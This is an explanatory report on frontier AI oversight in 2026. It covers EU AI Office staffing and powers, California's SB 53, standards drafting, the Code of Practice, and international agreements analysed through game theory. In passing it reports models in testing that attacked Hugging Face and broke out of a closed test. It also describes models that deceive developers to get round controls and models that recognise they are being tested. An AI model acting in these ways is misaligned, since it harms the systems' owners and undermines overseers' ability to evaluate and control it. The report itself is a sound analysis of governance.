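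Published figures for the office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different things. In June 2026, Virkkunen told Parliament that the whole office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The European Commission's web page lists "more than 125" for the whole office, which may be an older count. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in late July, which is probably a narrower count of the same safety unit.

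AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report, describes an open letter in which eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for 160 people by 2030. The think tank Pour Demain had recommended the same number, and Christoph makes clear that it meant people supervising general-purpose models. The request should therefore be compared with the 36 or 40 people who do that work, which makes it a request for about four times as many supervisors. Comparing it with the 140 people in the whole office makes it look nearly satisfied. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice asked for 100 people in the safety unit, which is still more than twice what it has.

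New staff at the EU's AI Office will not necessarily work on frontier models. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 people to handle the extra duties that came with centralising enforcement. Hiring specialists has also been difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. The British institute had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

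Besides the scientific panel, the office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser and set up a secure channel for whistleblowers to help it, as described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Whistleblowers could be especially valuable to a small regulator, since an engineer who knows where to look can save it months of work.

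Regulators of older technologies are much larger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had roughly 2,800 staff in recent years and oversees fewer than a hundred operating power reactors, along with other users of nuclear material. The Federal Aviation Administration employs about 45,000 people. Most of them run air traffic control, but several thousand work in its safety branch. By contrast, 36 people for the thirty-odd companies that received letters is about one person per company.

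The EU can't work out how many people it needs from these numbers, because nuclear inspectors work at individual plants, whereas thousands of copies of an AI model are identical and a small team can test one of them. The comparison does show how much governments have been willing to spend when they took a hazard seriously. But a large staff doesn't guarantee effective oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration had thousands of staff and still let Boeing do much of the work of certifying its own aircraft, which von Knebel argues contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes, in which 346 people died.

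### Models in testing, and the wait for Mythos

The summer's incidents all happened during tests, which raised the question of whether the Act applies before a model is released. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP (via The New Indian Express) that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

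The Act's text supports the lawmakers where a company is testing a model it has never released. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and that Article 2(8) puts this work outside the Act's scope. The company must still comply once it releases the model, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that developers must have dealt with the safety risks by then. This protects customers but not the owner of a website that an unreleased model attacks.

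The Commission has a better case in other situations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model used only internally as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that ran its commercial service with the help of an unreleased model could therefore be covered. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, although the drafters probably did not have in mind an agent that breaks out of a closed test. Stan reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already available in the EU, OpenAI had duties for it regardless of how it was using the model that week.

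Regnier's criterion, an effect on the internal market, resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions effects on the EU market. But that definition applies to models the Act already covers, so it can't easily bring in a model Article 2(8) excludes. Unless the EU's courts settle the matter or legislators amend the text, a company could contest a request about a model it has never released.

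In the spring of 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos worried European politicians. By June Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to the model. Yet AFP reported that the EU took months to test it, following US export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

The wait began before the AI Office could compel anyone, so it is weak evidence against the new powers. It does show that those powers are limited, because the threat of a European fine can't make it legal for a company to share a model abroad if American law forbids it. The Commission could keep the model off the European market, but its evaluators would still not know what the model can do, and people elsewhere could still use it to attack European systems.

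### Willingness to use the powers

The same official told AFP that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the office political backing and operational independence. The office has limited independence by design because it is a department of the Commission, and the commissioners who oversee it also deal with trade and relations with Washington.

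But the Commission was evidently willing to confront a large American company over competition. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and etailment reported in September that Google had changed how it presents search results. It is harder to predict whether the Commission would withdraw a model that European businesses use every day, because withdrawal would hurt those businesses as well as the developer.

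The Commission tells its critics that its powers are sufficient. Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and cites as proof that developers have already had to hand over information under them, although he declined to give details. Virkkunen said in October that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, and that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. She is largely right about the legal tools for models on the market. But her critics also complain about a lack of staff and political will, and developers' replies to compulsory letters don't address those complaints. The public cannot yet tell whether those replies led any company to change its safeguards.

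Virkkunen also said, according to cash.ch, that statements about AI wiping out humanity could be part of companies' marketing, but that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not release it. The Act gives her office the means to check such a claim itself.

### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California's SB 53 gives officials much weaker tools. It gives no official the power to test a model, demand its weights or order its withdrawal. Besides the published reports and frameworks described earlier, it requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also regularly send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models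 they use internally, a stage of development where the EU's authority is in dispute. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in a test of hacking skills and injured nobody, might not qualify.

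Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, where the heavier duties begin, and is negligible for the largest developers. The law's main strength is that it makes a large developer's published framework binding, so the company can be liable for breaking its own promises.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use this provision in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and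 said it was confident it had complied. The two sides disagreed about how to read a document that OpenAI had written and could revise. The Midas Project couldn't take the disagreement to court, because only the attorney general can sue under the law, and the attorney general has no duty to act on a complaint.

No federal agency has a frontier safety law to enforce, but the Federal Trade Commission can use its general powers against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, a commission official confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can demand internal documents, which might show that a company did not do what it promised. However, a law against deception works best when a company has made a clear promise, so it puts little pressure on developers that make few promises. The commission was also working on its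 policy statement about overriding state AI laws, which could free the same companies from some of the rules they faced.

### When the state is also a customer

Governments want AI companies to be safe, but they also buy the companies' products, hope for economic growth and military advantage from AI, and worry about falling behind other countries. The Commission says the AI Office's job is to promote AI innovation in Europe as well as enforce the Act. Benifei, one of the office's more demanding critics, also wants a publicly funded European AI laboratory. A government can honestly pursue both safety and innovation, but an official deciding whether to delay a model will also have to consider the government's own plans for it.

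In the United States, this conflict became public in early 2026. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might let a foreign adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

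The Pentagon had a serious argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a private supplier should not have a veto. One can accept that argument and still object to the method, because the department could have kept control over its operations by buying from someone else, without threatening Anthropic's business with other military contractors. The designation also gave every developer a commercial reason to avoid restrictions that a government customer might dislike.

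The dispute is weak evidence of how a safety regulator would behave, because the Pentagon was acting as a buyer. But the same president would appoint the officials who run any new federal regulator, and they would supervise companies that the armed forces depend on. European law would not have settled the dispute either. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, pointed out in May that the AI Act excludes military uses, according to Agence Europe.

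## How standards bodies write the technical detail

Under the AI Act, a high-risk AI system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act doesn't specify a figure for a program that sorts job applications, for example, or a way to measure its accuracy. Legislators rarely know enough to fill in these details, and a number in a statute is hard to update as the technology changes. Since the 1980s, EU product laws have therefore set broad requirements for goods from toys to medical devices and left standards bodies to write the specifications.

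The National Law Review describes two groups of high-risk systems under the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Frontier models fall under separate rules, but the high-risk rules are the best test so far of whether standards bodies can keep up with AI.

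A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that supports a law. Companies don't have to follow it, but if one does, and the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that its AI system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This rule is called the presumption of conformity. A regulator can still challenge the system, but it has to show where the system falls short. A company that doesn't follow the standard must prove compliance in some other way, so most companies will probably treat the standard as if it were the law.

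### From a request to the Official Journal

The Commission starts the process by sending a request to the European standards organisations. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies, for standards on AI. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee's membership at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries.

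The current version of the European Commission's request, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Each standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and identifies any requirements the standard leaves out.

Working groups inside the committee draft the text by consensus, which means that nobody keeps up a serious objection on an important point. A determined minority can therefore slow a draft down. The draft then goes to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments in their countries and vote. The drafters deal with the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again on the final text, with larger countries' votes counting for more. The European Commission told the EU's Ombudsman that it then reviews the standard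 and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to publish the reference in the Official Journal.

Only one AI Act standard, EN 18286, had completed this route by October 2026. It sets out how companies that provide AI systems should run quality management, the internal procedures they use to check their own work. The draft entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), says "this standard changes everything", a strong claim for one standard in a planned set covering ten areas.

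### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC were first due to deliver the whole set of standards by April 2025. They warned the Commission of significant delays in September 2024 and then missed the deadline. The Commission issued a new request on 23 June 2025 that gave them only ten weeks, until 31 August. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that they missed that deadline too.

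In October 2025 the two organisations took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, the organisations would also allow direct publication after a positive enquiry vote, without a second vote. Both measures save time but give people outside the small group fewer chances to change the text.

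By then, the high-risk duties were less than a year away, and companies were complaining that they could not prepare for rules whose details did not exist. The EU responded by postponing the duties through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites the late standards twice in its preamble as a reason for the change. It also cites the many member states that had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

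| Step | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of all the standards, first request | April 2025 | Missed |
| Delivery of all the standards, second request | 31 August 2025 | Missed |
| Delivery under the emergency measures | End of 2026 | One standard cited by October 2026 |
| Duties for sensitive uses (Annex III) | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

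The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once standards or other guidance were available, or on a final date at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. This was the better choice, because under the original plan a company with staff on the drafting committee could have gained from slow drafting. Such a company still has a reason to slow the drafting, because legislators have already postponed the law once over late standards and will find it harder to refuse another delay if the remaining standards are late.

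Nearly three years and five months passed between the first request and the first citation. Frontier developers release models far more often. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. At that pace, a developer would release about thirteen models in the time it took to produce one standard, and about five more during the sixteen-month postponement of the Annex III duties.

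The comparison is a little unfair to EN 18286, since good quality management doesn't change much from one model to the next. It would matter much more for a standard for testing a model's hacking skills, because the test could be out of date before the national bodies voted on it.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the membership of JTC 21 in *Bias baked in* (2025). It found that 55% of the 143 members represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Academics made up 16% and civil society 9% (*Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*).

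The Observatory's count covers only a sample, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants. The 143 people in it are less than half of the 300 or more that the ITU reports. The sample may also lean towards companies, whose staff have a reason to advertise their role. The Observatory quotes an Oracle executive, for example, who boasted on LinkedIn about the company's part in AI standards. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since national bodies cast the formal votes and a few well-prepared experts can write most of a draft.

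Defenders of industry's role usually argue that people who have never built an AI system can't write workable specifications for one. That is a good reason to include engineers, and the committee does seem to be short of knowledge. James Davenport, who leads the JTC 21 working group that deals with data, listed a lack of "specific knowledge in the committee" among the reasons for leaving one provision of the Act without a standard (Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). But including engineers does not require giving companies a majority or having the committee work in private. Some of the questions are also hardly technical. An engineer can measure how often a hiring program wrongly rejects women, but has no special authority on what rate is acceptable.

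The Observatory took its objection to secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The European Commission had already told it, in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and part of a code of conduct that binds all participants, but this does little for people who are not participants. The EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but the Ombudsman noted that the Court had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of members. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can only recommend changes, and many of the drafts are already well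 advanced.

A group of academics proposes a bigger change in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They accept that the present system works well for making products compatible and for setting minimum levels of health and safety protection, but for laws on digital services they want a second track in which the Commission itself presides over the drafting. That would make someone publicly accountable for the text, but it would also need the kind of specialist staff that the AI Office has struggled to hire. Counting the members of such committees can't settle the separate question of whether companies' influence on them amounts to regulatory capture.

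### The substitute for frontier models

The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any. It relies instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers the most capable models.

Thirteen independent experts, whom the AI Office appointed as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the Code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. They began on 30 September 2024, published three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline but just before the duties for model providers began on 2 August. The Code took just over nine months, less than a quarter of the time EN 18286 needed. This is probably mainly because the chairs could decide between competing comments, whereas a standards committee has to keep going until the objections stop.

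About two dozen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, but they have to show the AI Office that they comply in some other adequate way.

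The Code became weaker in some respects as the drafts progressed. The drafters added the two exemptions from outside testing described earlier. Early drafts also listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess, but the final list of four omits it. There is a reasonable case for omitting it, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even simple software can discriminate.

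Campaigners suspected that model providers' privileged access was to blame. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, complained that providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings. Article 56 of the Act encourages this imbalance by letting the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Talking to the companies was also sensible, since the Code is voluntary and would have achieved little if none of them had signed. But the companies could threaten to stay out, and campaigners had no comparable leverage.

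The Code also has less legal force than a standard. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but the preamble to the Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The AI Office can therefore accept that a company has followed the Code and still ask whether it has met the Act's requirements.

The Code also left some detail to be supplied later. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from the Commission department responsible for digital policy, tries to explain just one of the Code's commitments. It was published in October 2026, more than a year after companies had signed up to that commitment. Commitment 8 requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that this management works. The report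 interprets the wording as a lawyer would interpret a statute, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and produces a checklist.

### International and American frameworks

Companies outside Europe more often cite ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI. An accredited auditor can certify a company against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. Customers may require certification by contract, but no general law requires it, and it brings no presumption of conformity in Europe. The Commission's request allows European standards to build on international ones only where those are compatible with the Act's purpose. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead of simply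 adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which focuses more on an organisation's own objectives than on the health, safety and rights of the people its products affect.

NIST's framework, published in January 2023, groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary and offers no certificate, but American states can give it legal effect by referring to it in their laws. Colorado's original AI Act, since replaced, would have given companies that followed either document a possible defence in court. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a similar defence to a company that finds its own violation while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account. In each case the legislature relied on technical detail it did not have to write, though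 neither document limits what a model may be able to do.

### Risks that nobody knows how to test

A standard records what practitioners already agree on, a more basic problem that faster committees with better members would still face. In its request, the Commission tells the drafters to reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as developed technical capability that is "accepted as good practice". It adds that this need not include the latest research if that is still experimental. This is a sensible precaution for medical devices, but experimental research is often all that exists for frontier AI.

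Davenport's group ran into the problem on a much easier question. The Act let developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if this was "strictly necessary" and other data would not work. The group left the provision out of its standard, partly because it was a permission rather than a requirement, and partly for "lack of prior art". Nobody had an established method for deciding when such data was strictly necessary, and Davenport wrote on his slide that help would be welcome.

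Loss of control is even harder to evaluate. Evaluators can test whether a model deceives its developer when it has the chance, but they do not agree on how many such tests are enough, or what a good result proves about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was being tested. The Code of Practice deals with these problems by asking for state-of-the-art evaluations and leaving much of the choice of method to the developer.

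Writing a detailed standard too early could make things worse. If a committee settled on a weak test for loss of control and the Commission cited it, any developer whose model passed would gain the presumption of conformity. The AI Office would have to argue against a test the Commission itself had approved. Until researchers have a test they trust, the looser wording of the Code may be safer, even though it lets developers choose many of the tests their own models have to pass.

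## How agreements between states are made and kept

A European fine has little effect on a company that sells nothing in Europe, and a strict law in one country may push risky work into another. Governments therefore sometimes try to restrain one another by agreement. There is no world government to enforce these agreements, so they last only while each party sees a reason to keep them. States may fail to agree on restraint even when all of them would gain from it. A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, shows why.

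### Two states deciding whether to race

Suppose states A and B each choose either to restrain their development of advanced AI or to race ahead. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do best if both show restraint. But a state that does so alone gets a payoff of 0, when it could have had 1 by racing. If A expects B to race, A will race too, and the same is true of B. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need one another to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

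A's best choice depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint earns A an average of 4p, while racing earns 3p + 1(1 − p), or 2p + 1. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2p + 1, or p ≥ 50%. A government that thinks its rival is only 40% likely to show restraint will race, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

Verification, or checking whether the other party is keeping an agreement, lowers the trust required. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to cut its payoff from 3 to 2, racing would earn only p + 1, and the threshold would fall to one third. Early warning can also protect the state that kept its word. If that state could respond in time to get 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold would again be one third, even with cheating still worth 3.

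The problem is much worse if cheating is worth 5 points. Racing then yields 4p + 1, always one point more than restraint, so no level of trust is enough. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Assurances can't solve it, because each side would gain by cheating even if it were certain of the other's good faith. An agreement could still hold if a breach carried a penalty of more than one point, or if the states expected to deal with each other many times and a cheat would lose future cooperation. Losing future cooperation is not a sufficient deterrent if a single successful breach could decide the contest permanently.

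States' incentives to keep an AI agreement depend mainly on what a lead in AI is worth, how much danger the leader itself would face, and how quickly others would notice a breach. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A state that believes this has a strong incentive to cheat. Chatham House, a London think tank, sees a similar belief behind the competition between the United States and China. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, including the people of the country that built it. If they are right, a state gains nothing by racing, whatever its rival does.

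Politicians' speeches are weaker evidence of which game they think they are playing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", which suggests that he thinks a lead is well worth having. Xi Jinping has asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control. His request seems to fit a stag hunt, but a country that is behind has reason to ask for restraint whichever game it thinks it is playing.

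### How three treaties fared

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a successful agreement. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Industrial countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and in 1992 they agreed to end it by 1996. Poorer countries got an extra ten years and, from 1990, a fund to help with their costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

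Restricting CFCs under the Montreal Protocol cost unusually little. Chemical companies could make substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. An American government analysis found that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, so it was hardly in a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made free-riding expensive. AI has no equivalent substitute yet, because nobody has a method of building equally capable systems that are reliably safe.

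The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors. Governments report their own figures, and scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell again. Scientists could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it leaves nothing in the atmosphere that they could measure from another continent.

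The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had neither inspectors nor a natural alarm of this kind. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

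Negotiators spent much of the 1990s designing an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violations while exposing military and commercial secrets. The objection had merit, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment, and a dangerous quantity of a pathogen fits in a small building. The convention may still have done some good, since no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. But it did not prevent the most serious breach, the Soviet Union's secret weapons program.

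Nuclear safeguards work more like a financial audit. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, before the country could turn it into a bomb, which means within about a month if the material is already in a usable form. In the two-state game, this early warning protects whichever state kept the agreement.

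The agency's worst failure was in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited the declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq pursued a bomb in buildings it had not declared, some of them on the same site. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors also missed the secret programme that Libya gave up in 2003. After Iraq, the agency drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors ask for access to undeclared places, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

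In 1992, inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The country obstructed further checks, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Sanctions followed but did not reverse the programme. Inspection can give other governments time to act, as it did here, but it can't ensure that they respond effectively.

Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty by 1975. Safeguards were only part of the cause, because American security guarantees also gave many allies less reason to build a bomb.

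### What states have agreed about AI

Governments have held AI summits since November 2023, but none has produced a treaty. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit of May 2024 is best known for companies' own safety promises. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general pledge of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

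In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Finland and Norway proposed something more specific. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
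- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

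By 21 September, 22 people had signed, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China and Britain had not signed, and neither had France, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out.

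The call is cautious on the points that matter most. It proposes to "explore" an institution without promising to create one, and it addresses its request for mandatory testing to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory. But its signatories are a broad group, and the institution they describe would have the power to enable verification, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks.

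France held its own meeting on 9 November. About 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Official copies differ on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The Canadian copy describes its list as still "being updated", which explains the additions.

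The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The call therefore covers two of the leading American developers and none of the leading Chinese ones.

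Its most useful promise is that developers will have fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model, "including during training and internal use", a stage that most safety laws barely cover. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep the promise without changing anything. Governments and companies also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, which would make models easier to compare. But the signatories set no shared limit on acceptable risk.

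Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work "if there is no teeth" and no regulators to follow up. He may be too pessimistic about incident reporting, since governments and companies both benefit from hearing early about an attack. His criticism is stronger where a promise would cost a company money or delay a release.

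The United States and China, the countries with the most to restrain, have held their own talks on AI. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent later described its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

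It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. Bessent had said the two sides would advance it in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report from that day, said officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Afterwards Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA noted that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. It is therefore less formal than the agreement between President Biden and Xi on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House put in writing in November 2024.

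| Agreement | Does it bind? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | No | Nobody | Embarrassment at most |
| Paris call, November 2026 | No | Nobody has the job; outside evaluators may notice some breaches | Bad publicity; possibly a deception case against a company in the United States |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No treaty | Each government watches the other | The other side may stop talking |
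| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, November 2026 | No; spoken only | Nobody | Nothing specified |

An incident channel can still be useful. If an AI system attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and two months later signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But talking helps most in a stag hunt, where each side mainly needs reassurance that the other will cooperate. If either government believes it could win outright by racing, a hotline does not remove that temptation.

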